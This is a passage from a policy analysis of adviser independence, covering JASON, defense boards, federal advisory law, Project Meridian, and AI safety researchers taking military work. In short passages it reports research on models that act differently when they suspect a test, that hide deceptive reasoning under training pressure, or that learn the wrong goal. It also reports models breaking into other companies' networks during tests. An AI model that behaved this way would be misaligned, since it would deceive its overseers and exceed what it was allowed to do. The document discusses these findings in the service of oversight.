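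Many scientists saw this as punishment. Garwin had helped defeat a project the president wanted, and other current and former members of the committee had publicly opposed Nixon's plan for a missile defense system. Many of their universities were centers of opposition to the Vietnam War. Nixon's staff had come to see the committee as a group of opponents with access to the White House.

But Nixon had other reasons. He said he wanted a smaller White House staff, and the same reorganization abolished the Office of Emergency Preparedness and the National Aeronautics and Space Council, neither of which had embarrassed him in this way. The committee had also been losing influence since the mid-1960s, as the Pentagon built up its own technical staff and the National Security Council took over more of the advice on arms. If Nixon had still relied on the committee, he might have tolerated some dissent.

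Dissent probably made the committee easier to abolish, but Garwin's testimony alone is unlikely to have ended it, since Nixon waited more than two years after it to act. The episode could still discourage later advisers, because a scientist willing to risk her own seat may hesitate if her colleagues could lose theirs too. Congress created a new White House science office in 1976, so presidents went about three years without one.

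### JASON and its single contract

JASON is a group of a few dozen scientists, mostly university professors, that has studied technical problems for the Pentagon and other agencies since 1960. Garwin was a member for many years. Members hold security clearances, do most of their work over the summer and receive a daily fee. They also choose new members. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, has managed the group's contract.

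JASON chooses its own members, and in 2002 it refused to admit three people picked by its sponsor, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky new technology for the military. DARPA stopped paying, and a more senior Pentagon research office took over the contract. JASON's members could afford to refuse because they had university salaries. But DARPA had a fair complaint that the group had too many physicists and knew too little about newer fields such as computing, which can happen when a group chooses its own members.

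In late March 2019 the Pentagon told MITRE that it would not renew the JASON contract and gave it about a month to finish up. Other agencies ordered their JASON studies through the same contract, so one office's decision threatened the group's work for all of them. The Pentagon said its needs had changed, ending the contract made economic sense, and it still wanted independent technical advice.

JASON survived because it had support elsewhere. Within weeks the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that looks after nuclear warheads, arranged a temporary contract. Congress then told the secretary of defense, in the defense authorization act for 2020, to seek JASON's advice on a continuing basis. By December 2019 the group had completed a study for the National Science Foundation on foreign influence in American research.

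There is no good evidence that the Pentagon ended JASON's contract in 2019 because of unwelcome advice, and it did not cite any particular finding when it did so. JASON had given plenty of such advice. In 2006 it found that most types of plutonium core in American warheads would last at least 100 years, which weakened the case for a large new factory to replace them. The agency that had planned the factory still kept JASON going after the Pentagon ended the contract. In a study published in 2017, JASON told the Pentagon that the leading AI methods were still immature in reliability, accountability and resistance to attack.

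JASON's arrangements mainly protect its members' judgment, since no official can replace a skeptical member with a friendlier one. They give the group less control over what it studies and what it publishes, because the agency that orders a study usually sets the question and decides whether to release the report. A safety laboratory on the same terms would be more vulnerable, because its staff would not have professors' salaries, as JASON's members do.

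### Richard Perle's client

Richard Perle, a former Pentagon official, became chairman of the Defense Policy Board in 2001. The board advises the secretary of defense on strategy, and its members serve without pay. Perle also worked as a consultant and investor.

In March 2003 The New York Times reported that Global Crossing, a bankrupt telecommunications company, had agreed to pay Perle $725,000 to help it overcome Pentagon and FBI objections to its sale to investors from Hong Kong and Singapore. The agencies objected on security grounds, and $600,000 of his fee depended on the government approving the sale. A draft court statement prepared for Perle mentioned that his position on the board gave him special knowledge of security matters. He called the reference a mistake. Shortly before, The New Yorker had reported that he was also a partner in a firm that invested in security technology.

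Perle denied wrongdoing. He resigned as chairman on March 27, saying he did not want the controversy to distract Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld during the invasion of Iraq, and promised not to keep any fee from the sale. He stayed on the board until the following year. In November 2003 the Pentagon's inspector general concluded that he had broken no ethics rules, partly because he worked for the board too few days a year for some restrictions on outside work to apply to him.

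The inspector general found that Perle had not broken the rules, but the rules left out many conflicts of interest. The company's promised payment gave him a reason to want a particular decision from officials in the department he advised. His position could help the company even if he never raised the sale at a board meeting, because those officials knew who he was.

Other members had such ties too. The Center for Public Integrity, which investigates money in politics, reported in 2003 that at least nine of the board's 30 members had links to companies that had won more than $76 billion in defense contracts over the previous two years. Most of that money would have gone to the companies whoever sat on the board, so the report indicates how many members had a possible conflict, but not how much they gained from their advice.

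### Eric Schmidt and the AI commission

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, is a closer parallel to AI safety work. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and its 15 members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission urged the government to double civilian spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. It also recommended faster military adoption of AI and better testing, and opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons.

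In October 2022, CNBC reported that Schmidt and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he was chairman. He made a few of these directly, and most came from venture capital funds that he or his family's foundation had helped finance. The public could not see his financial disclosures to the commission. A spokesperson for Schmidt said he had followed all the rules, and CNBC did not report that he had broken the law.

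It is hard to tell whether these investments affected the commission's conclusions. Many advisers with no AI investments also wanted the government to spend more on AI research. Schmidt was already publicly enthusiastic about AI, so he may have invested because he believed in it, rather than the other way round. He was one of 15 commissioners, but several others worked for companies that sold AI or cloud computing to the government, so they were not well placed to correct a shared bias in favor of buying more.

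The commission closed in October 2021. Schmidt then funded a new organization, the Special Competitive Studies Project, to continue its work, and the commission's executive director and several staff members joined it. They may have wanted to continue work they believed in. But a safety researcher on the staff of a similar commission could also see its wealthy chairman as a possible future employer.

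### The nuclear commission of 2023

In October 2023 another commission created by Congress, the Congressional Commission on the Strategic Posture of the United States, warned that the country would soon face two nuclear rivals of comparable strength, China and Russia. It recommended changing the size or makeup of the American nuclear force, including by adding more B-21 bombers at nearly $700 million each.

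The Guardian and Responsible Statecraft then investigated the commission's 12 members and reported that nine had direct financial ties to contractors that would benefit from the recommendations or worked at think tanks with considerable funding from weapons makers. The commission disclosed none of these possible conflicts in its report or at events promoting it.

Some of the nine had much closer ties than others:

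- Jon Kyl, the vice-chairman and a former senator, had registered in 2017 to lobby for Northrop Grumman, which makes the B-21. He was later a senior adviser at a law firm that lobbies for Pentagon contractors.
- John Hyten, a retired general, became an adviser to the head of C3 AI, a company that works with defense agencies, in March 2023. The commission's report called for the country to stay at the cutting edge of AI.
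- Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, who had run the nuclear agency that rescued JASON, joined the board of a nuclear weapons contractor in 2021.
- Leonor Tomero, who had worked for groups that favor arms control, joined a lobbying firm with military clients in September 2023, a month before the report came out.
- Matthew Kroenig worked at the Atlantic Council, a think tank that takes money from several large contractors.

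The total of nine is therefore a poor measure of industry's influence. Tomero's new job came too late to have affected most of the commission's work, unless she was already expecting it. Kroenig's employer received the contractors' money, but the article doesn't trace any of it to him. Kyl's past work is a more serious concern because it was for the maker of a bomber that the commission wanted more of, although he had done it years before he joined.

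The commission's executive director, William Chambers, replied that members of Congress had chosen the commissioners for their experience and that the commissioners had to follow congressional ethics rules. He did not respond to a request for a copy of those rules. The president of Tomero's firm said that none of its clients had tried to influence the commission and that there were no conflicts of interest. Most of the commissioners did not respond to questions.

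The commissioners may have been right about China and Russia. People who know nuclear weapons well enough to advise on them have often worked for the companies that make them, which is a reason to appoint some of them. But it doesn't explain why readers of the report had to learn about their jobs from journalists.

### New leaders who emptied the boards

The secretary of defense can dismiss members of most Pentagon advisory boards at any time, and recent secretaries have used this power on a large scale. In the last weeks of President Trump's first term, Pentagon officials removed members of the Defense Policy Board, including Henry Kissinger and Madeleine Albright, and put political allies of the president on other boards. When Lloyd Austin became secretary in 2021, he dismissed hundreds of members from dozens of boards and ordered a review of which boards the department needed. His spokesman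 said that the late appointments had worried Austin and that treating all members alike was the fairest approach.

Austin's dismissals removed the people Trump had appointed late in his term, along with many experts whom nobody had accused of anything, and suspended most of the boards' work for months. In April 2025 Hegseth also dismissed the members of most of the department's advisory boards, including those on science, innovation and policy. The department said it needed fresh thinking to match its new priorities.

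The Department of Homeland Security had gone further in January 2025 by dismissing all members of its advisory committees. One committee was a board on AI safety and security. Another, a panel of experts, was investigating how Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone networks and had to stop before it finished. The department said it wanted to stop the misuse of resources and focus on national security.

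These mass dismissals are poor evidence of punishment for dissent, because none was aimed at a particular adviser's findings. A new administration can fairly choose its own advisers. But an adviser who knows that the next secretary may dismiss everyone has less reason to begin a slow study, and one who hopes to stay on has a reason to avoid offending either party. If most members leave every four years, a board also loses the people who remember what the department promised to fix.

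### What the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972, partly because it feared that industries were using advisory groups to influence officials in private. The act covers groups that the president or an agency sets up or uses to get advice, unless all their members are federal employees. Its main requirements are:

- a public charter that describes the group's purpose and normally expires after two years unless the government renews it;
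- members who are "fairly balanced" in their points of view;
- advance notice of meetings, which the public may attend, and public access to the group's papers;
- a federal official who approves the agenda and attends the meetings;
- steps to stop special interests, or the official who appoints the members, from improperly influencing the advice.

The act does not exclude people with a financial interest. A committee on drones may include a drone manufacturer, as long as its other members bring different views. Agencies have a lot of freedom to decide which views a committee needs, and judges have disagreed about whether courts can overrule them. In 2020 a judge found that a Justice Department commission on policing broke the law because all its members came from law enforcement. He eventually let the department publish the commission's report with a notice about the violation.

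The Federal Advisory Committee Act generally requires open meetings, but an agency can close one that would reveal classified information, and the Defense Policy Board has met mostly in private. Under the act, the public can learn who the board's members are, but little about what they tell the secretary of defense.

A group can also fall outside the act altogether. Groups of experts who each give an individual opinion, without agreeing on joint advice, are usually exempt, as are subcommittees that report only to a larger committee. In a 2005 case about Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, an appeals court decided that outsiders who attend an official group's meetings do not count as members unless they have a vote or a veto. The act applies to advice for the executive branch, so it does not normally cover a commission that works for Congress, as the nuclear commission did.

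The most important gap in the Federal Advisory Committee Act for military research concerns panels run by contractors. In *Food Chemical News v. Young* (1990), an appeals court ruled that the act did not cover a food safety panel that a private scientific society had set up and managed under a government contract. JASON, which works through MITRE, does not operate as a federal advisory committee either. This has probably helped its independence, because a federal official would otherwise have to approve its agenda and attend its meetings. But it also means JASON has no legal duty to balance its members' viewpoints or make its papers public.

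The AI commission that Schmidt chaired held many of its early meetings in private. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued it, and in 2020 a federal judge ruled that the Federal Advisory Committee Act applied to the commission. The commission then had to open its meetings and records, well before it finished its final report. The act did not require it to publish Schmidt's investments.

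### Project Meridian

On September 30, 2026, Hegseth commissioned Project Meridian, a 120-day study of the weapons and technologies the military will need in future wars. Demarest reported in *Musk returns to Trump world for Pentagon war study* (2026) that the project brought Elon Musk back as an adviser to the Trump administration. Musk, whose companies include SpaceX, is leading the study with Palmer Luckey, a co-founder of the weapons maker Anduril, and Newt Gingrich, a former speaker of the House of Representatives.

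Critics have focused on AI weapons, but the study also covers biotechnology and directed energy, such as lasers. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Project Meridian* that the findings are due on January 28, 2027, as a public report with a classified annex. Academic, policy and industry experts will help the three leaders, who will work under Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer.

Musk and Luckey could benefit from the results, because Hegseth's memo asks the project to propose ways to start developing, testing and fielding new weapons, and both men's companies sell to the military. *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future* (Turse, 2026) reports that Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare on the same day, and that the command will have its own budget and power to buy equipment. Anduril makes the kind of weapons the command is likely to buy. The memo that set up Meridian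 has only four paragraphs, and Turse found little in it beyond a demand that the United States dominate new ways of fighting.

On November 2 the watchdog groups Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), Public Citizen and the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) sued the department, Hegseth and Michael. Their *Complaint* (2026) argues that Meridian is an advisory committee under the 1972 act and has not complied with it. According to the complaint, Meridian had already held at least two closed meetings without a published charter. The groups say that none of its announced members would weigh the public risks of relying on AI in war against the benefits.

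The department had answered some of these concerns before the lawsuit. According to The Dispute Index's *Project Meridian lawsuit* (2026), a spokesperson told NPR that MITRE is responsible for the analysis and recommendations and applies safeguards against conflicts of interest. The department also said that a research center run by MITRE would manage the study and write the final report. It did not say whether Musk and Luckey were temporary government employees, who would be subject to the criminal law on conflicts of interest, or contractors, who generally would not. Anduril and Musk's company SpaceXAI did not respond to NPR's questions about conflicts.

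The legal dispute depends largely on who controls the group. If MITRE set it up and runs it, the department can compare Meridian to the food safety panel of 1990. Scott Amey of POGO disputed this in Federal News Network's *Pentagon sued over its Project Meridian advisory committee* (2026), saying that the department was presenting the project as "some kind of contractor-like service" but that the memo described something else. He has a good argument on the public facts, because Hegseth created the project, announced its leaders, set its task and fixed its deadline, whereas the private society in the 1990 case had chosen its own experts. The department's best evidence is that MITRE controls the drafting.

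On November 16 the three groups asked the court to halt the project until it complied with the act and to order the department to keep its records. They also want to stop the department from relying on the project's recommendations, according to POGO's *Watchdogs Seek Ruling to Halt Pentagon Panel Stacked with Defense Industry Insiders* (2026). A ruling after January could come too late to change who takes part.

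Public Citizen, one of the plaintiffs, campaigns on the dangers of AI weapons, and its co-president, Rob Weissman, predicts that Meridian's members will recommend "much more Pentagon spending" on the weapons they make. Readers will be able to check that prediction against the public report. Even if Weissman is right, that won't show that the members gave dishonest advice, because a panel whose members owned no shares might also want more drones. It would be stronger evidence if the report recommended products that only Anduril or SpaceX could supply, or left out known faults in them.

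A safety researcher could help such a study by asking how a proposed weapon might fail. But she would have less than four months, and the project's leaders would include the makers of some of the systems she questioned. If she wrote about a fault in a classified system, her warning would probably go into the annex, and readers of the public report might not learn about it.

### Who appoints, pays, dismisses and publishes

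The table compares the terms on which these bodies gave their advice.

| Body | Who chose the members | Who paid | Who could dismiss them | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President's Science Advisory Committee | The president | The White House, for part-time work | The president | The White House, though Garwin spoke for himself |
| JASON | Existing members | Agencies that ordered studies, through MITRE | A sponsor could drop the whole group but not pick which members left | Usually the agency that ordered the study |
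| Defense Policy Board | The secretary of defense | Nobody, as members serve unpaid | The secretary | Mostly the department |
| AI commission | Members of Congress chose 12 of 15, and cabinet secretaries the rest | The federal government | Members served until the commission closed | The commission, except for classified material |
| Nuclear commission | Members of Congress | The federal government | Members served until the commission closed | The commission, except for classified material |
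| Project Meridian | Hegseth named the three leaders | The department funds the study, but any pay for its leaders is not public | Hegseth could presumably end the study | The department |

The two commissions that Congress created had the strongest protection from the Pentagon. The secretary of defense could not dismiss most of their members, and the commissions could publish anything that wasn't classified. But they are also among the bodies with the most extensive known ties to industry. Protection from dismissal makes it easier for an adviser to criticize the Pentagon, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest she has if she owns shares in a company that sells to it.

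Unpaid advisers were not necessarily independent either. Perle, like other members of the Defense Policy Board, received no salary for serving on it. Members therefore need other income, which may come from people with an interest in the board's work. JASON's members also had outside jobs, but universities had little to gain from any one of JASON's answers. Garwin worked for IBM, which did not build passenger jets. For a safety researcher on an advisory board, a university post would therefore create fewer conflicts than a job at a company selling AI to the military, even if both employers let her speak freely.

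These bodies are well known because somebody objected to them or because something went wrong. Many other advisers have criticized a weapon in private and changed an official's mind, but no public list of them exists. The cases can therefore show how an adviser's independence may fail, but not how often it does.

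## Evidence and argument about AI safety researchers themselves

No known study follows AI safety researchers from before they take a security clearance or defense money until some years afterwards. Such a study would have to record what each researcher thought and worked on beforehand, and compare the group with similar colleagues who took neither. This would be hard because few people do this work, much of what they write is secret, and OpenAI has not named its cleared researchers.

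There is an argument about whether AI companies' idea of safety has already weakened military standards, and a public record of how staff at OpenAI and Google reacted to their employers' military deals in 2026. The record doesn't show which of them, if any, held clearances. Most spoke before or soon after the deals, so the record shows what they thought at about the time any effect of classified work would have begun.

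### The charge of "safety revisionism"

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute accuse AI companies and AI safety organizations of replacing the strict methods of defense engineering with vaguer ones under the same names.

Their argument starts with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the first atomic bombs, asked how much risk the public would accept in return for a technology's benefits. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level of everyday risks. He thought that in a democracy engineers should calculate the risk and public institutions should decide how much is acceptable. Engineers can then test a system against that limit. Under one common scheme, the strictest level allows a system to fail at most once in every 10,000 times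 it is needed, and the loosest allows one failure in ten.

Nobody has agreed on such limits for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies and safety organizations have set their own, and justify them by citing an arms race with China and "existential" risks that Khlaaf and Myers West consider speculative. Some familiar terms have changed meaning in the process.

| Term | In defense engineering | As AI companies use it, according to Khlaaf and Myers West |
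|---|---|---|
| Safety | Keeping a system from harming people, the environment or military assets | Making a model follow human intentions, or keeping dangerous abilities from spreading |
| Safety case | An argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for one use in a defined setting | A basis for setting targets, or an argument that a model won't undermine its developer's safety measures |
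| Red-teaming | A staged attack that tests whether an organization can detect it and respond | Probing a model for harmful outputs and then adjusting its safeguards |

Khlaaf and Myers West object that a general test can't show that a system is safe for a particular job. Aviation regulators approve a specific aircraft design against specific requirements, and have no test for vehicles in general. By the same reasoning, doing well on puzzles doesn't show whether a model can pick out military targets. An officer who hears that a model has a "safety case" may assume it meets the standard he knows, and approve it.

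Their main defense example is Task Force Lima, which the Department of Defense set up to figure out how to evaluate models like ChatGPT. They say it tested general capabilities when it should have used established military methods. The task force ended with the creation of a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation".

In 2026 Khlaaf made a related criticism of the risk forecasts that AI companies agreed to give the Pentagon. She told The Intercept that the companies' forecasts so far had offered little evidence and emphasized risks that the companies benefit from raising, again naming the arms race and existential risk. Such warnings could help sales. A company that warns of a race gives the military a reason to buy quickly, and one that says its next model might endanger humanity implies that the model will be extremely powerful.

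### Who has captured whom?

Khlaaf and Myers West mostly describe companies influencing the military, whereas the worry about embedded researchers is that the military will influence the researchers. If they are right, safety researchers helped companies capture the part of the Pentagon that tests AI. They offer no data on individual researchers, such as whether anyone's views changed after they took defense work. The policies and papers they criticize appeared before the four companies signed their 2025 contracts with the Pentagon, so those contracts can't have caused the change in vocabulary. Some companies may already have had military customers in mind, though.

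The argument is incomplete even as a charge against the companies. It shows that terms changed meaning in a way that could make models easier to sell, but not that anyone changed them for that purpose. A safety researcher who borrowed the term "safety case" may have wanted to bring more rigor to her field, and Khlaaf and Myers West accept that applying systematic safety thinking to capability tests can be useful. On Task Force Lima, they show that the department chose methods they consider weak, but not that company researchers persuaded it to.

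The evidence is therefore strongest for a change in vocabulary. That change could still narrow the questions individual researchers ask. A researcher who has learned that safety means alignment may spend a year checking whether a targeting model deceives its operators and never ask how often it mistakes a bus for a troop carrier. But she would have learned that definition in her training, and might make the same omission in civilian work.

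Events have also complicated the charge that the companies exaggerate speculative dangers. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into other companies' networks during tests. A company that predicted such a break-in in 2025 would have been right, even though the warning might have looked self-serving. Khlaaf cited the disclosures as a reason to doubt that the companies were fit to help build safeguards. The break-ins are also a reason to take more seriously the fear of models acting on their own, which she and Myers West had treated as speculative a year earlier.

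### The case for being present

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also worries that the Pentagon tests AI badly, but wants more alignment researchers involved. CNAS's *Off Target* (Caleb Withers, Jay Kim and Ethan Chiu, 2026) notes that the Pentagon's AI strategy accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". If the military is going to use these systems anyway, it needs people who understand how they fail.

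Withers and colleagues argue that ordinary testing can miss the most serious failures. Engineers can trace the logic of conventional software, but a large AI model's behavior depends on as many as trillions of numbers learned in training. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a course. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went right. It had learned the wrong goal, and no test with the coin in its usual place would have revealed this. A targeting system with a similar flaw might get better at finding the wrong targets as it became more capable.

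Models may also behave better when they detect a possible test. In some evaluations, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 percent of the time that it might be undergoing a test, compared with less than 10 percent for the previous version.

The paper's most persuasive example is a purchasing rule that could backfire. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers can sometimes read there that a model is about to deceive someone. An official might sensibly refuse to buy any model whose reasoning contains such passages. Developers would then have a reason to train their models to stop writing them, which could hide the deception without removing it. An official who didn't know the research would probably not foresee this.

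Khlaaf and Myers West are more skeptical of alignment research, but the two papers conflict less than they seem to. Measuring the agent's failure rate would not have exposed its mistake unless someone had thought to move the coin, and an army can't use a test for deception to decide how many misidentified vehicles to tolerate. Both papers say the government should not rely on developers' own assurances.

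Withers and colleagues don't discuss how defense work might affect the experts they want to recruit. They recommend independent evaluators because developers have conflicts of interest. But they also want the government to clear outside experts in advance and keep them on standby through its existing contracts with AI developers. In an emergency, some of the people judging a model might therefore work for the company that sold it.

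OpenAI defends its own deal on similar grounds, saying the military "absolutely needs strong AI models" because potential adversaries are adopting AI too. Gold reported in *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal* that Sam Altman told staff governments should work with companies that enforce safety standards rather than those with fewer protections.

This argument is a reason to think that a refusal by OpenAI would not have kept AI out of the military. Whether having its researchers involved makes military AI safer depends on what they can see and change. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, said that responsible deployment requires "the direct involvement of AI experts in consequential AI use cases", as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*. Altman, however, told staff that OpenAI can't weigh in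 on individual uses, such as which military operations are good or bad. Both statements could be true if the experts advise only on whether a model is reliable. A researcher could then object that the model misreads satellite images, but not that a strike is wrong.

### Interests on both sides

Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, supported the CNAS paper. It is a major funder of AI safety research, so it and the researchers it supports may gain influence if governments hire alignment specialists. CNAS says it keeps sole editorial control of its work and lists its donors every year. Those donors have long included weapons makers such as Northrop Grumman. OpenAI is paid under the contract it is defending.

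The critics have interests too. AI Now campaigns against the power of large technology companies, and Khlaaf practices the kind of safety engineering she wants the Pentagon to rely on. According to The Intercept, Brad Carson, a critic of OpenAI, co-founded a political group that lobbies for AI safety regulation and is partly funded by Anthropic.

Carson's main point was that government lawyers might not count it as "surveillance" if the Pentagon used a model to compile files on citizens from commercial databases. Readers can assess this without trusting him by comparing it with the clause OpenAI added on March 2, which forbids deliberate "tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including through purchased personal data. The clause addresses part of his concern, but the published text doesn't define those three words.

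### What OpenAI's staff did

The OpenAI employees who signed the open letter against the Pentagon's demands did so before the company announced its deal, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI leadership defends deal with Pentagon as employees wait in limbo*. Some safety staff then criticized the deal under their own names. Kahn reported that Leo Gao, who works on alignment, accused OpenAI of allowing "all lawful purposes" and adding "window dressing" to make the limits look stronger. Jasmine Wang, who works on safety, asked for independent lawyers to analyze the revised wording. She later shared some legal analyses that supported OpenAI's reading and others that attacked it.

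Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, wrote that he didn't think the deal "was worth it". He later said he was "incredibly proud to work somewhere where people can speak their mind". But one of his colleagues would talk to CNN only anonymously, according to Gold.

Caitlin Kalinowski resigned from OpenAI on March 7 over its deal with the Pentagon. She accepted that AI has a role in national security but said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal weapons without human authorization were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Robotics head resigns after deal with Pentagon* (2026). OpenAI replied that she had been responsible for hardware and operations in its robotics division and was not a researcher, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026). Her resignation shows that the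 deal led a senior employee to leave, but it is weak evidence about safety researchers.

Boaz Barak stayed at OpenAI despite misgivings about military work. In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, he explained why he thought the deal could do some good. He regards harm to democracy as one of AI's greatest risks, and he hoped public attention to the deal would lead the industry to track mass surveillance as carefully as it tracks biological weapons. His conditions were that OpenAI start with the least risky uses and not let its models help select targets without "very extensive testing".

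Barak's post may be sincere, but he was also defending the deal for his employer. He spoke for OpenAI in a public question session that weekend, and The Information reported that he joined Altman and Mulligan in trying to calm worried colleagues.

One reader accused Barak of a change that sounds like cultural capture. In the comments on *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, Barak distinguished between an elected government that takes actions he disagrees with, including going to war, and one that uses his system to undermine democracy and stay in power. The reader, who is not American, replied that "what matters to alignment researchers" had been narrowing from all of humanity to the people of one country. That would be a serious change, but the reader cited no earlier statement in which Barak held the wider view, so Barak may always have worried most about democracy at home.

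### The researcher who left Google

Google signed its own agreement for classified work in late April 2026. More than 600 employees, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents, had signed a letter asking it not to, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. DeepMind staff in Britain later voted to unionize over military contracts (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*).

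Alex Turner, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, spent months trying to prevent the deal and left on June 9. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) says he gathered about 250 signatures for a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and wrote a 25-page proposal for contract limits and an internal review body. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, referred the proposal to senior policy staff. Turner says they passed him on to junior colleagues and did not give him an assessment before Google signed.

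Hassabis has said he preferred a seat "at the table", where he could help decide safety questions, to a formal system of control. Turner replies in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that the Pentagon deal may have been the clearest test the company would ever face, and that the staff who objected won no binding limits. He asks when their influence would work if it failed then.

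Turner can't see what insiders may have prevented, and he admits that Hassabis might have averted something worse. He also acknowledges that Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review. So insiders may sometimes stop a particular project even when they can't change a general contract. Turner had hoped that Dean would threaten to resign over the deal. Dean has since left Google, according to a comment on *Why I left Google DeepMind*, but it is unclear whether he left because of the deal.

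Despite his view of seats at the table, Turner gives a good reason to have qualified people at classified sites. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* he argues that one of the best ways to catch a deceptive model is for trained staff to read its written reasoning. He believes Google's models will run on military computers that send nothing back to the company, and that by default nobody at those sites will have the training to do this. Military employees could do this work instead of Google's staff.

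The campaign may have affected the Pentagon more than it affected Google. Several Google researchers, including Dean, had signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. A former official told The New York Times that their signatures added to some officials' doubts about Google, which had already dropped a military contract in 2018 after staff protests. The doubts didn't stop the deal, but when a company sees that its employees' opinions worry a large customer, it has a reason to want them to speak out less, even if it never disciplines anyone.

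### What this reveals about cleared staff

The public objections show that safety researchers at OpenAI and Google were willing to criticize a military deal their employer wanted, but not that cleared researchers could do the same. Gao and Wang were discussing contract language that anyone could read. A cleared researcher's most important objections would concern what a model did inside a classified system. She could not post those on X, and if she resigned, she might not be able to explain why.

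Outsiders could therefore learn almost nothing from her silence. She would be silent about a classified project if it was going well, if it was going badly and she had reported this internally, or if she had stopped noticing its faults.

Resignations also change who is left. Suppose six of ten researchers on a team support a military deal. Of the four who oppose it, two resign and two refuse to apply for clearances. If all six supporters get clearances, everyone on the cleared team will support the deal, although nobody has changed their mind. An outsider who compared the cleared team with the original ten might mistake this for capture. The cleared team might still become less independent over time, because nobody on it would be inclined to raise the opponents' objections.

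Few people seem to have left over the deals, so resignations alone probably haven't changed these teams much. Turner knew of only one other person who left Google over its agreement, a director of Android security.

### What would support or weaken the claim

The signatures on the open letters and the court brief are a useful starting point for the missing study, because they record what some named researchers thought before most of this work began. In a few years, someone could check which signatories had taken work that required a security clearance, and compare their later publications with those of signatories who had not.

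The number of researchers would be small. Suppose a company has ten cleared researchers, and each has a one in five chance of becoming more favorable to military AI over two years for unrelated reasons. On average, two would, but four or more would about one time in eight by chance alone. Even twice the expected number would therefore be weak evidence of capture.

Several findings would strengthen the claim that defense work is capturing safety researchers:

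- Signatories who took cleared work came to view military AI in general more favorably, while those who stayed out did not.
- Cleared researchers stopped publishing on unclassified faults that matter to military users, while uncleared colleagues continued.
- OpenAI's models began helping to select targets, and the researchers who had called for extensive testing never asked the company to confirm publicly that it had taken place.

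Khlaaf and Myers West's broader charge needs different evidence. According to CNAS, Congress has required the department to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. The charge will look much stronger if the framework relies on general capability tests and sets no failure limits for particular uses, and if records show that company safety researchers argued for this approach. Strict limits for each use would weaken the charge.

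Other findings would count against capture. The risk forecasts that companies send to the Pentagon might, once released, turn out to include warnings that made the companies' own products harder to sell. Records might also show that cleared researchers objected to particular military uses and that the department changed or stopped some of them. A few such cases would show that people inside the system could still object, though not that the researchers caught everything they should have.

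## Which safeguards preserve independence

Nobody has tested safeguards on safety researchers who work with a military. The evidence comes from other professions and from agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI made with outside evaluators in late 2026. Most safeguards address only one pressure. A researcher who sells her shares no longer has a financial stake, but her findings may still be secret. Even if she also has a right to publish, she may have come to think like the officers around her.

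### Disclosing a conflict

Disclosure is easy and common. A researcher tells readers who pays her so they can decide how far to trust her. But Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) that disclosure can make advice worse.

In one experiment, students estimated the value of coins in several jars. They saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned more for accurate estimates. Each student also received a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar closely. Some advisers earned more if the student was accurate, and others if the student guessed high. Only some of the students whose advisers benefited from high guesses were told about that incentive.

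Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average, those with a hidden conflict about $20.20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24.20. Disclosure raised the suggestions by about $4, but estimators who knew of the conflict discounted the advice by less than $3 more than those who didn't, and they earned less.

Advisers may have exaggerated because they expected estimators to discount their advice. They may also have felt that a warning entitled them to exaggerate. A researcher who states on the first page that the Department of Defense paid for her work might likewise feel freer to judge its system leniently.

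The advisers in this experiment could not avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein later let advisers choose whether to accept one, and found that those who had to disclose it were more likely to turn it down. Disclosure may therefore work best when it comes early enough to put someone off a bad arrangement.

Disclosure also gives critics evidence they can use. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, promises to disclose any conflict of interest it can't remove. It has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) cites this admission to argue that METR isn't independent. Outsiders don't know who OpenAI's cleared researchers are, so they can't debate those researchers' independence in the same way.

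### Recusal and divestment

If a researcher sells her shares or steps aside from decisions that affect them, readers no longer have to correct for her interest. Federal officials who must sell assets to take a post can postpone the capital gains tax if they reinvest in government bonds or broad funds, which removes one reason to keep the shares. A researcher who can't sell can step aside instead, but a small team may then have nobody else who understands the system.

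Companies apply a similar rule to evaluators. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially.

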